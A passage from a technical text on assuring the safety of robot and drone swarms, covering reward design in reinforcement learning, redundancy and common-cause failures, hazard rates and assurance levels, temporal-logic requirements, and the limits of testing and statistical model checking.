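A fault in a proof doesn't show in the swarm's behaviour until a rare sequence of events exposes it, so an assessor has to look for warning signs in the proof itself. A proof is suspect if it doesn't state its timing assumptions or dismisses cases as similar to earlier ones. Hand proofs can also be too cautious. Bérard and colleagues checked a second exploration rule, which its designers had proved only for groups of roughly 17 robots or more, and found that it also worked in several cases outside the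 proof. Machine-checked proofs prevent most reasoning slips, but someone still has to confirm that the assumptions fit the robots.

### Policies that earn the wrong reward

Engineers commonly train swarm policies by reinforcement learning. Simulated robots try actions and receive numerical rewards, and the training program adjusts a neural network to collect more reward, so nobody writes the resulting control rule directly. If the reward differs from what the designers want, training will favour behaviour that earns more reward over the behaviour they intended.

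Suppose warehouse robots are trained with a score that adds 1 point for each parcel delivered and subtracts 10 for each collision. A shortcut through a busy aisle allows five more deliveries an hour but causes 0.3 more collisions an hour. It gains 5 points and loses 3, so training favours the shortcut. A larger penalty would reverse the result in this case, but with any finite penalty, enough extra deliveries would still outweigh a collision. A training score that rises along with the number of near misses is a warning sign, so an assessor needs to see the two figures separately.

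Swarms add the problem of deciding which robot deserves the reward. *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026) describes the easy case, in which every robot receives the whole group's reward and so gains only when the group does. Robots that learn separately have only their own rewards to learn from. A robot that blocks a doorway while delivering its parcel may earn its full reward while four others wait behind it. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) divides the group's reward according to what each robot did, but it can be hard to tell whose action caused an outcome.

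A reward can also produce group behaviour that nobody specified. In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained simulated predators and prey. A predator gained 1 point for touching a prey, and the prey lost 1. Both lost small amounts for accelerating and turning, and 0.1 for touching a wall in a walled arena. The prey got no reward for grouping, but they herded when predators chased them in open space, flocked when there were no predators, and swirled together inside walls.

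To find out why, the researchers placed an imaginary prey, invisible to the others, at points all over the arena and recorded how the policy would steer it. The prey were heading for the boundary between the predators' territories, the line where the two nearest predators are equally far away, and they followed this line as the predators moved. Because all the prey ran the same policy, they headed for the same boundary and ended up together. The prey still grouped when the team retrained the policy without information about neighbours' headings, but the coordination disappeared without relative positions.

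The reward suited a study of how groups form, and the herding was not a safety failure. The same reward would be dangerous on real drones because it doesn't penalise prey for touching one another. Agents that collide in the simulator push apart like springs, but real drones can break their rotors and fall. The penalty for touching a wall is also small, with nine contacts penalised less than one capture. The mechanism behind the herding also suggests that robots trained to keep away from people might gather midway between two of them, where each robot is as far as it can get from both but the group is in the way of anyone crossing.

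Unplanned behaviour can be useful. *Micro-Swarm Locomotion Optimization in Dynamic Flow using Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tiny simulated swimmers that learned to move upstream in a pulsing flow. Each forward pulse pushed them back, and they recovered the distance whenever the flow slowed or reversed. The reward didn't specify this technique. It depends on the pulses, so a policy that performed well throughout training might fail in a steady flow.

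### Larger swarms and real robots

A policy can fail when the swarm is larger or smaller than the groups it trained in. The policy of Mi and colleagues takes the nearest six prey and six predators as input and fills any unused places with zeros. The same network can therefore run in a group of any size, but its inputs still change with group size. If the number of robots in the same area quadruples, neighbouring robots are on average half as far apart. If robots were never that close together in training, the training results don't show how the network will respond.

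Small groups cause a different problem. A policy trained only in full groups first receives the filler zeros when robots are missing. A zero can also mean that a neighbour is at exactly the robot's own position, so the network may react to a robot that isn't there. Either problem is likely to appear as jitter, jamming or contact that begins when someone adds or removes robots, with no change to the software.

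Policies sometimes still work when the number of agents changes. Mi and colleagues found that simulated prey still converged on the boundary after such a change. The result is encouraging, but it covers one behaviour in one simulator, and converging on a boundary is a much weaker property than avoiding collisions.

The reality gap, the loss of performance or safety when a controller moves from simulation to physical robots, affects handwritten rules as well as learned policies. In 2021, Jung and colleagues tested Adaptive Swarm, a handwritten program. With a reaction distance of 0.4 metres, it completed 200 simulated runs without a crash. When they flew six small drones with the same setting in a 3-by-4-metre laboratory space, two collided. With a reaction distance of 0.6 metres, the drones finished the course safely.

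The crash in the first real flight probably happened because the simulator left something out, not because of bad luck. The 200 clean runs show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1.5 per cent of simulated runs crash, so a crash in the first real flight would be a considerable coincidence if the simulator were accurate. The real drones wobbled around their planned paths, perhaps because of air currents and measurement noise. This wobble is visible before anything collides, so engineers can compare recorded and simulated paths for early warning. One flight with each setting is not enough to estimate a real crash rate.

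Learned policies are probably more prone to faults than handwritten rules, because training rewards whatever works in the simulator, including tricks that depend on the simulator's errors. Garg and colleagues rated reinforcement learning with built-in safety constraints as offering guarantees in theory but not in practice. The theoretical guarantees depend on assumptions that real robots may not meet.

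### When redundancy helps

Developers often argue that a swarm is robust because it has no single point of failure. In 2006, Winfield and Nembrini complained in *Safety in Numbers* that researchers made this claim much more often than they supported it with evidence. The simplest version of the argument multiplies the robots' chances of failure. If each of ten robots has a one-in-ten chance of failing, and one survivor can finish the job, the chance that all ten fail and the mission is lost is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

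This calculation is sound when any robot can do the whole job alone, faulty robots stop without hindering the others, and failures are independent. A field survey in which any drone can take over another's strip may come close to meeting these conditions. The beacon task does not, because it needs five working robots and one robot with faulty motors can hold back the rest.

Robots that run identical software can all fail for the same reason, so their failures can't be assumed independent. Suppose a swarm of ten robots needs at least five working to complete a mission, and each robot has a one-in-a-hundred chance of a hardware fault during it. If the faults are independent, the chance of losing six or more robots is about one in five billion. Now suppose that in one mission in a thousand, the swarm meets a situation that the shared controller handles wrongly on every robot. The chance of mission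 failure rises to about one in a thousand, nearly five million times higher.

Shared rules can also create a single point of failure in a design that seems to have none. In one search program that Jung and colleagues tested, drones bid for tasks in an auction. Crashed drones stayed in the auction, and when one of them won a task, the others waited for it indefinitely, so the crash of any one drone could halt the whole search.

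Giving the robots different controllers would make identical mistakes less likely, but engineers would then have to check how every combination behaves together. Adding random choices to one shared controller is easier, but the results are mixed. Jung and colleagues repaired one program's method of flying around obstacles by adding randomness and another's by removing it.

Even perfect redundancy protects only the mission, and adding spare robots makes the swarm more likely to injure someone. If each robot has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting somebody during a mission, the chance that at least one robot in a swarm of 100 does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent.

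## Setting safety requirements for each robot and for the swarm

Few people would accept a 9.5 per cent chance of injuring someone on each mission, but the requirement "the swarm must be safe" doesn't specify what chance is acceptable or which harms count. Engineers usually begin with a hazard analysis, in which they list the ways the system could do harm, rate how severe each would be, and limit how often each may happen.

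### Hazards and tolerable rates

*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) carries out this analysis for a search-and-rescue swarm that would fly over thinly populated land, out of its pilot's sight. The team has designed the swarm but not yet built it.

| Hazard | Severity | Tolerable rate per hour | Equivalent to fewer than one event in |
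|---|---|---|---|
| Several drones collide with each other or the ground | Catastrophic | Below 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion hours |
| An intruder takes control of the swarm | Catastrophic | Below 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion hours |
| One drone crashes out of control | Hazardous | Below 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |
| The command link fails | Major | Below 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| The swarm fails to detect what it is searching for | Minor | Below 10⁻³ | 1,000 hours |

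The team rated the crash of a single drone on nearly empty land as hazardous, although it would probably hurt nobody. Their reason was that a drone out of control can leave its permitted area, enter airspace used by other aircraft or hit other drones in the swarm before it crashes.

A failed search is rated "minor" even though a casualty whom the drones miss may die. The team took its severity scale from civil aviation, which is mainly concerned with harm that aircraft cause, and a swarm that overlooks someone usually leaves that person no worse off than if it had never flown. But the person may be worse off if rescuers skip an area because the drones have searched it.

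An hourly rate also needs to specify whether it applies to each drone, each pair of drones or the whole swarm. If the crash limit applies to each drone, a swarm of 50 could lose one every 200,000 hours and still comply. Collisions involve pairs, and a swarm of 50 has 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. To keep the whole swarm below 10⁻⁹ collisions per hour, each pair must stay below about 8 × 10⁻¹³. Doubling the swarm to 100 drones reduces the limit for each pair to about a quarter of that.

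### From severity to design assurance levels

Ten million hours is about 1,140 years of continuous flight, so nobody can confirm such a rate by watching one drone. Aviation regulators therefore also set rules for how carefully engineers develop each function. A design assurance level sets the rigour required, from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor), to E, which requires no structured development process.

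| Function | Possible failure | Severity | Level in the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety monitoring | The monitor misses a fault | Hazardous | B |
| Flight and navigation | The drone loses track of its position or tilt | Hazardous | B overall, C for each of two duplicate channels |
| Swarm coordination | The drone broadcasts corrupted flight paths | Hazardous | D, because a level B monitor checks the paths |
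| Power management | The drone misreports its battery charge | Major | C |
| Target detection | The drone misses the target | Minor | D |

Giacomossi and colleagues lowered the level for navigation because a crash would require both channels to fail. Each fails about once in 10,000 hours, so the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, a tenth of the limit. This assumes that the channels fail independently. The team acknowledges that a shared power supply or clock line could undermine a similar assumption about the safety monitor and the mission computer. A shared part could also disable both navigation channels. If one channel failure in a hundred had a shared cause, the rate of both failing together would be about 10⁻⁶, ten times the limit.

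The level for swarm coordination is more questionable. The team rated corrupted flight paths as hazardous, although it lists their effect as a collision between drones, which its own hazard table rates as catastrophic. It then compared the remaining risk with a limit of 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁹. The team argues that redundancy in the design removes the need for level A, but it still has to show that the remaining risk meets the stricter limit. Assessors should check that each hazard has the same severity in every table.

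### When every robot complies and the swarm fails

A swarm needs requirements of its own as well as requirements for each robot. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the international safety standards for service and industrial robots covered individual machines but not the collective behaviour of a swarm. Their paper, *AERoS*, proposes a process for assuring emergent behaviour and gives example requirements for robots that store and fetch coats in a public cloakroom.

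One requirement for individual robots is that each robot outside the delivery area must move at least once every 100 seconds. A requirement for the swarm is that fewer than 10 per cent of the robots may be stationary outside that area at any time, and a robot counts as stationary once it has not moved for more than 10 seconds. Suppose 20 robots outside the area each wait for 90 seconds, move for 10 and wait again, at staggered times. Every robot meets the individual requirement, but each counts as stationary for 80 seconds in every 100. About 16 robots are therefore stationary at any moment, while the swarm requirement allows only one.

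Physical robots have broken a swarm requirement too. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, ran five robots in a mock cloakroom 3.7 metres square. The robots wandered at random until they found a carrier (a small platform for coats), then took it to a deposit zone, avoiding obstacles on the way. The team marked a red zone in front of the fire exit, which no robot was allowed to enter, and a half-metre amber zone around it, which only one robot was allowed to enter at a time. In five trials of 200 seconds each, a robot was in the red zone for 73 seconds on average, and more than one was in the amber zone for 44 seconds.

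Engineers could fix the red-zone problem for each robot separately, and the team suggested putting a radio beacon at the exit for the robots to avoid. The amber limit, however, restricts the number of robots in the zone. A robot alone there breaks no rule, so each robot would need to know whether another was already inside.

### Three requirements as formulas

Requirements in plain English are often ambiguous about timing. *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Winfield, Sa and colleagues, 2005) explores using temporal logic to state swarm requirements exactly. Temporal logic adds expressions such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. In the formulas below, G means "always", F means "eventually", the arrow means "if … then", and times are in seconds.

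| Plain requirement | Formula | Read aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Robots keep their distance | `G≤1200 (distance(i,j) ≥ 2)` for every pair | "At every moment in the first 1,200 seconds, robots i and j are at least two metres apart." |
| Robots come back | `G (airborne(i) → F≤1200 on_base(i))` for every robot | "Always, if robot i is airborne, then within the next 1,200 seconds it is standing on its base." |
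| The swarm rarely loses connection | `P<0.001 (F≤1200 split)` | "The probability that the swarm splits at some time in the first 1,200 seconds is below one in a thousand." |

The distance formula is written in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities. Subtracting the required two metres from the actual distance gives a margin of 0.3 metres when the robots are 2.3 metres apart and −0.1 metres when they are 1.9 metres apart. A test can therefore show how close the swarm came to a breach as well as whether one occurred.

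Common temporal logics have no symbol for "for every pair", so those words are outside the formula. With ten robots, an engineer can write out a copy of the formula for each of the 45 pairs, but this doesn't work for a swarm whose size changes. Experts who reviewed *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025) identified this as a limitation for swarms and groups of satellites.

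For the return to base, the formula in the table starts a new deadline whenever a robot is in the air. The shorter formula `F≤1200 on_base(i)`, or "within 1,200 seconds, robot i is on its base", is useless because every robot starts on its base, so even a robot that never returns satisfies it before take-off.

The third formula uses a probabilistic temporal logic, in which P stands for probability. Here, "split" means that at least two robots have no chain of radio links between them. In their 2024 study, Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote similar formulas for PRISM, a model-checking program that can calculate the value of P. They also used PRISM to check whether the red zone stayed empty in every run of a model built from simulation data. It produced a counterexample in which a robot entered the zone about 11 seconds after the start.

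Only two of the 116 requirements that the space catalogue is based on were probabilistic, although its experts thought that real requirements are rarely completely certain. Engineers may be writing "always" where they mean "almost always". If so, a proof attempt will fail, or succeed only because the model leaves out the rare events.

Engineers can write requirements in restricted English and use a tool to translate them into temporal logic, instead of writing the formulas by hand. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes using a tool called FRET to do this for a requirement about keeping a safe distance from obstacles. The English sentence states when the requirement applies, which component it covers and what that component must do. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) recommends first sorting requirements by kind, such as timed, untimed or probabilistic,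 so that engineers can choose a suitable logic and checking tool for each.

### Counting robots with Swarm-STL

Many tasks need a certain number of robots, but it doesn't matter which ones. *Swarm-STL* (Cheng, Niu and colleagues, 2025) extends signal temporal logic with conditions that are true when at least a given number of robots satisfy them. A requirement for watching a fire might be `F≤600 G≤300 (at least 5 robots in area)`, which means that within 600 seconds, a 300-second period begins in which at least five robots are always in the area. They need not be the same five throughout, so a robot with a low battery can hand over to another. Swapping robots this way could be dangerous when they are holding up a load.

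In a simulation, the team gave four groups of 20, 5, 15 and 30 robots four destinations that needed at least 20, 5, 25 and 10 robots. Only the group of 30 could supply 25, and the planning program assigned every group to a destination it could serve. In a separate test, the program planned for eight robots in four groups in about 36 seconds, while a program that planned for each robot separately had not found a plan for seven robots after 15 minutes. The faster program plans each group's path in advance, and all the robots in a group move identically along it. Its speed was therefore shown for fleets with preplanned paths, but engineers could use the same formulas to state requirements for a self-organising swarm.

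Requiring only a minimum number of robots to comply is appropriate for tasks but rarely for safety, because a rule that at least 95 of 100 robots must keep clear of people would allow up to five to hit them. Cheng and colleagues instead require every pair of robots to keep their distance from each other and every robot to avoid obstacles.

### Ten questions that formulas leave out

A formula can cover only hazards that someone has thought of and modelled. Hunt and Hauert's 2020 checklist is broader. They illustrated it with an imaginary swarm of 100 floating robots that use coloured lights to show pollution in a harbour.

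| Question | Harbour example |
|---|---|
| 1. Is this an ethical use of a swarm? | Pollution monitoring serves the public, but the designers must consider privacy. |
| 2. Does it comply with the law? | Harbour, maritime, environmental and safety rules apply. |
| 3. Can people analyse its failures? | The robots or outside cameras record what happened. |
| 4. Can users prevent unwanted behaviour? | An operator can stop the robots by radio and gather them for collection. |
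| 5. Can one robot cause physical harm? | Each is too small to damage boats and too big for birds or fish to eat. |
| 6. Can the swarm cause physical harm? | Robots that crowd together could damage boats. |
| 7. Can one robot's behaviour be unsafe? | Flickering lights could alarm people for no reason. |
| 8. Can a failure of the swarm's behaviour be unsafe? | Pollution could go unnoticed, or false alarms could disrupt the harbour. |
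| 9. Can someone hack one robot? | An attacker could reprogram it or falsify its readings. |
| 10. Can someone subvert the swarm? | An attacker could introduce false robots or fake pollutants. |

Questions about ethics, law and accountability do not translate naturally into formulas. A swarm could meet every distance limit and still collect private information, or leave investigators without a record after an accident. The checklist also has separate questions about one robot and the whole swarm for physical harm, behaviour and security. Hunt and Hauert warned that swarms could block exit routes in warehouses, and a team including Hauert later measured such blocking in the mock cloakroom.

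The answers can conflict. In the harbour, the stop command brings all 100 robots to one place, but crowding is the danger under question 6. The designers would need to choose a collection area away from boats or bring the robots in a few at a time. The checklist has no pass marks, so engineers could disagree about whether an answer is good enough. It is better for finding missing requirements than for deciding whether a swarm meets them.

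### Who decides how much risk is tolerable

Regulators supply some of the numerical limits. Giacomossi and colleagues used SORA, a risk-assessment method from an international group of aviation authorities, which rates their mission as medium risk. SORA requires recognised airworthiness standards at that level, so the team adopted civil aviation's limits. The applicant still describes the mission and rates the hazards, and both affect the resulting limits. A limit chosen for thinly populated land is no longer appropriate if the search moves to a crowded campsite.

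Other limits can come from physics. When a motor fails, uneven thrust tips the drone, which reaches an angle *θ* after a time √(2*θ*/*α*), where *α* is its angular acceleration. In the same study's example, a thrust difference of 60 newtons acts on an arm half a metre long, and the drone's moment of inertia is 0.25 kg m², so its angular acceleration is 60 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 120 radians per second squared. The drone can't recover beyond 30 degrees, or 0.52 radians, which it reaches after about 93 milliseconds. The team set the response deadline at 100 milliseconds, which is about 7 milliseconds too late in this example.

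The researchers chose the limits for the cloakroom themselves, based on the hazards, what they could measure and which values were realistic for the robots. A safety engineer then reviewed them. Some of the limits still don't work. One requirement allows fewer than one high-impact collision, meaning none, in a day without faults. Another allows such collisions to rise by less than 0.1 per cent when a tenth of the robots lose communication, but a percentage increase from zero is undefined. Even if the normal figure were an average above zero, engineers would have to count about a million collisions to measure it to within 0.1 per cent.

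Neither team reports asking the people who would be near the robots what risk they would accept. Limits based on what the robots can achieve may be looser than visitors would want. Hunt and Hauert recommend that researchers develop a swarm together with its users, but bystanders may face the risk without the benefits that users often get.

### Turning assumptions into an operating envelope

Requirements also need to state the conditions under which they apply. Several of the space catalogue's experts noticed that its patterns contained no assumptions about the robots' unpredictable surroundings. Giacomossi and colleagues write each safety rule as a contract, which pairs assumptions with a guarantee. In one contract, a drone returns to base if it has received no signal from the swarm for a set time. The contract guarantees this only if the drone's safety monitor has power and its radio hardware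 is active.

An assumption is usable in the operating envelope when it has a measurable limit, a person or system to check it, and a planned response if conditions pass the limit. The Melbourne crew had a wind limit of 8 metres per second, but nobody measured the wind at show height.

The 2023 cloakroom requirements specify a dry, smooth floor with a slope of at most 20 degrees, steps no higher than half a centimetre, and up to four robots and boxes per square metre. The 2024 trials had five robots and three carriers in 13.7 square metres, or about 0.6 per square metre, so they provide little evidence about a crowded cloakroom.

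The requirements also restrict the swarm to places where people carry devices that report their location to the robots. This is the only requirement that Abeywickrama and colleagues didn't check in simulation. It is probably also the hardest to enforce at events with up to 10,000 visitors, because someone could easily leave the device in the coat they hand in.

An envelope can relax one condition if it tightens another, such as allowing longer delays at lower speeds. Under the nine-metre braking rule, two robots stay at least two metres apart if each travels no more than 3.5 metres before stopping. With a one-second delay, a robot moving at 5 metres per second exceeds that limit, but one moving at 2.7 metres per second travels 2.7 metres during the delay and about 0.7 while braking, or 3.4 in total. An operator could therefore slow the swarm instead of grounding it when the radio channel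 is congested, as long as the robots slow down before they come within nine metres of each other.

### Formulas that are true when the swarm has failed

A swarm can satisfy a formula and still do something its designers wanted to prevent. *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) examines the alpha algorithm, a rule meant to keep robots together by radio. A robot moves forward until it has too few neighbours in range, then turns back. The paper's requirement, `G F connected(i)`, is that every robot repeatedly has at least one neighbour in range. A swarm can meet this requirement even after splitting into separate groups.

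Dixon and colleagues pointed out that a swarm of four or more robots could split in two and still satisfy this formula. The six robots that formed two clumps in the earlier example would satisfy it permanently, because each has a neighbour two metres away. Dixon's team checked swarms of only two or three robots, so this did not affect their results, but someone who reused the formula for a larger swarm could prove that it holds and still lose half the robots. Requirements for one robot can't rule out a split either, and RoboStar's report on the same rule, *alpha algorithm*, covers a single robot.

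The formula also sets no deadline, so a robot could be out of contact for an hour between connections. Adding a deadline would fix that, but preventing a split requires a condition on the whole network, such as the one used above to define "split".

A requirement can also fail because it describes what a robot detects instead of what is there. Under the cloakroom rules, robots must stay below 0.25 metres per second within three metres of a visitor. If an engineer writes this as "if the robot detects a visitor, it moves slowly", a robot with a broken sensor can meet the requirement while moving at full speed near a visitor. The condition has to refer to the visitor's actual position, even though this makes the proof harder and requires an assumption about the sensor.

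Before attempting a proof, engineers can catch many of these mistakes by testing the formula on recordings of plainly wrong behaviour, such as a swarm split in two, a robot that never returns or a visitor whom no robot detects. If the formula is true for any of these recordings, it needs rewriting.

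## How much testing and simulation can establish

Months of flight without breaking a well-written requirement are some evidence that a swarm is safe. The strength of that evidence depends largely on how long the swarm has flown, and the strictest safety targets require more flight hours than any test programme can supply.

### The rule of three

If a drone fails at random, at an average rate of *λ* per hour, the chance that it flies *N* hours without failing is e^(−*λN*). A record of *N* hours without failure therefore rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, every failure rate that would have made such a record less than 5 per cent likely. The highest rate not ruled out is the one at which e^(−*λN*) = 0.05. This gives *λN* = ln 20 ≈ 2.996, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*N* per hour. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

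The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the rule for some medium-risk drones. Under EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022), a designer can fly 3,000 successful hours to show that loss of control happens less than once in 1,000 hours. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority requires between 30 and 30,000 failure-free hours at the four lowest of six risk levels (*GM1 Article 11 Annex E*) and considers the method infeasible at the highest.

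EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets a target of fewer than one collision with a crewed aircraft in 10 million flight hours, for airspace where pilots mostly keep themselves apart. After *N* flight hours without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*N*, so demonstrating the target with test flights alone would take 30 million failure-free hours. A ten-minute show of 500 drones adds about 83 aircraft-hours, so the operator would need 360,000 shows, or one every night for nearly 1,000 years. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/*N* and the total to about 570,000 shows.

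Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that tracking how the failure rate falls as engineers fix faults doesn't avoid the need for excessive testing. Engineers also can't run several separately written programs and multiply their failure rates, because no experiment can confirm that the programs fail independently at the very low rates life-critical software requires. Updates can require still more testing, since EASA warns that a design change might invalidate hours already flown.

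### Shared causes and pairs of drones

The estimate of 360,000 shows is too low because it treats each drone's flight as separate evidence. Thirty-six clean shows with 500 drones add up to 3,000 aircraft-hours but only six hours of fleet operation. For a fault that brings down the whole fleet, each show is a single trial. After 36 clean shows, such a fault could still happen as often as one show in 12. Showing that it happens no more than once in 10 million hours of fleet operation would take 180 million clean shows.

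For drone displays, EASA recommends examining common-cause failures and consulting the regulator about adapting the risk assessment. It leaves the risk of drones hitting each other to future revisions. For planning test flights, EASA uses the ASTM standard F3478-20, which is intended for at most 20 aircraft per pilot, so it doesn't fit a show in which one pilot flies 500.

Collisions happen between pairs of drones. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and 500 drones form 124,750. Suppose each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of colliding during a show. With ten drones, there would be a collision about once in 22,000 shows, so even a long series of tests would probably find none. With 500 drones, about 12 per cent of shows would have a collision.

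This overstates the growth if drones only come near their neighbours. If each of 500 drones can reach only six others, 1,500 pairs could collide, and about one show in 670 has a collision. But some faults involve more than two robots, as the simulated Adaptive Swarm crash did, and 500 drones form more than 20 million groups of three.

### Statistical model checking

Simulated flights are much cheaper than real ones. In statistical model checking, a computer runs a probabilistic model many times, checks each run against the requirement, and reports the fraction that meet it, with a margin of error. The method only needs to run the model, so it works for both handwritten and learned controllers. *Learning Distributed Controllers for V-Formation* (2020) used it to estimate how often a learned controller brought a flock into a V formation. *AS2FM* (2025) applies it to software built on ROS 2,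 a common framework for programming robots.

The Hoeffding bound can be used to calculate how many runs are enough. After *k* independent runs, the chance that the observed fraction is wrong by *ε* or more is at most 2e^(−2*kε*²). For a margin of 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence, *k* must be at least ln 40 / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 runs. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs needed. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper-Pearson method, which works directly from the binomial distribution and needs at most 9,701 runs for the same margin and confidence.

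A margin of 0.01 is too wide for rare failures. If the requirement is that a swarm splits in fewer than one mission in a thousand, an estimate of "between 0 and 1 per cent" doesn't show whether the swarm meets it. If none of the 18,400 runs contains a split, the rule of three gives a much tighter upper bound of about one in 6,100.

Software can also report margins of error that are too narrow. Budde and colleagues surveyed ten tools that choose the number of runs to reach a requested precision, and only two used a provably sound method by default. PRISM, the program from the cloakroom study, was one of the other eight. In one test case, a textbook interval that should have contained the true value 95 per cent of the time did so only about 39 per cent of the time, because 500 runs usually missed a rare outcome with a large effect. An assessor should therefore ask which statistical method produced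 a margin of error.

### What simulators leave out

These margins apply to the simulator. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) can extend them to a real machine only by assuming that the simulator exactly represents the robot's random behaviour in use.

In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming*, Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt modelled small aircraft that search a disaster area by following virtual scent trails, as ants do. Exhaustive model checking worked for up to seven aircraft, and statistical model checking extended the results to 20. The model assumed that flying at different heights always prevented collisions, although 2.6 per cent of 7,500 aircraft had collided in the earlier simulations on which the model was based. The assumption was reasonable for estimating how soon the swarm would reach someone, but it means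 the model cannot be used to estimate the risk of collision, however many times it is run.

Simulation can also misrepresent radio links. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) developed their software in a simulator with ideal communication, but outdoors each drone received only about 60 per cent of the messages it should have.

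Some researchers expect their simulators to match only the behaviour of the whole swarm, not of each robot. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) takes this approach, and *Analytical Swarm Chemistry* (2025) notes that differences between supposedly identical robots prevent perfect reliability. Such a simulator can be good enough to predict that robots will form a circle, but it provides much weaker evidence about collisions, which depend on the exact paths of individual robots.

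Outdoor tests would expose many of these gaps, but researchers rarely run them. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 papers on swarm control, verification and task management, presented at four robotics and control conferences over five years. Only 8 per cent included any outdoor experiment, and 1 per cent tested more than three drones. The survey didn't cover journals or company tests, so there is more outdoor experience than these figures suggest. However, an assessor may not be able to see the companies' results.

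Researchers probably rely on simulation because of the cost and effort of large physical experiments. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* describes such experiments as a significant practical challenge and relies on sets of 100 simulated trials. Even 100 trials without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 3 per cent. Phillips and colleagues flew eight drones outdoors, and the drones detected all 140 collisions the team tried to force, but that result is still consistent with missing about 2 per cent of collisions.

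### Searching for rare failures

Engineers can also search for failures instead of waiting for random runs to produce them. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three aims: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how likely failure is.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested two search methods on the software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while the researchers added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs.

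One method, adaptive stress testing, trains a second program to choose errors that cause a collision, and rewards it for choosing plausible ones. The truck collided in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs. The other method trains a generative model on the error patterns that bring the truck closest to a collision, then generates new patterns from the model and repeats the process. It caused collisions in only 3.1 per cent of 300 runs, but its errors were more varied and more likely to occur in practice. Neither figure estimates how often the truck would crash in use, because both methods searched for errors that lead to collisions.

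Wei, Timmis and Alexander (2017), in *Evolving Test Environments to Identify Faults in Swarm Robotics Algorithms*, searched for obstacle layouts that would break up a flock of ten simulated robots. Their program scored each layout by how badly the flock lost its alignment and cohesion, then combined the most disruptive layouts and changed them at random, repeating this over many generations. The search revealed faults in the flocking algorithm. However, the team assumed that collisions did no damage and left them out of the score, so the search did not target the failures most likely to hurt someone.

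A search that finds no failures doesn't establish that the failure rate is low. Stress testing often keeps finding versions of one failure, and fixing it may leave others in place. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a generative model that covered most known failures still missed a few very rare ones.

When engineers deliberately search for failures, they have to correct for the conditions they chose before they can estimate a probability. Suppose one flight in 10,000 meets a severe gust. Engineers simulate 1,000 flights that all meet one, and 200 crash. The chance of a crash from such a gust is 0.2 / 10,000, or one in 50,000 flights. Importance sampling makes a similar correction for every run, giving a failure less weight the more the search raised its probability. The result is only as accurate as the original figure for how often severe gusts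 occur, which has to be measured.

Engineers can also divide a rare event into stages, as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) does for network failures. Suppose a collision has a one-in-a-million chance. Plain simulation needs about 100 million runs to estimate this with a typical error of 10 per cent. Suppose also that the drones must pass through six stages, each closer to a collision, and one run in ten gets from each stage to the next. Engineers can save the runs that reach a stage and start new ones from there. In the ideal case, about 32,000 partial runs give the same precision.

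### Choosing between tests and proof

A sceptic could reply that many useful systems enter service with test evidence but no proof. According to EASA's *Means of compliance (MoC) for the design of UAS*, designers can still propose flight tests as an alternative for the medium-risk class. The CAA also lets operators build up evidence in service. In its example, an operator who flies 3,000 hours over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre without losing control may then gain approval for areas with up to 5,000.

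In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that only following a standard can mean missing chances to reduce risk. Testing can also expose false assumptions in a proof. A proof that assumes every message arrives establishes little about drones that receive only 60 per cent of them, and the first day of outdoor flying would probably reveal the problem.

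The sceptic is right about failures common enough to count and about how the equipment physically behaves. The case for proof is strongest where a dangerous combination of events is too rare to turn up in tests, or where there are too many combinations to try. The CAA advises using model checking or other analysis for software that can't be assessed accurately from operating hours.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Reason |
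|---|---|---|
| A drone loses control less than once in 1,000 hours | Flight tests | A designer can fly 3,000 hours. |
| A search usually finds its target | Simulation, checked against flights | Failures are common enough to count. |
| A drone starts braking within 0.2 seconds | Measurements on real drones | A proof about the controller can only assume this. |
| No order of delayed messages sends two robots to the same place | Proof | The dangerous order may never occur in tests. |
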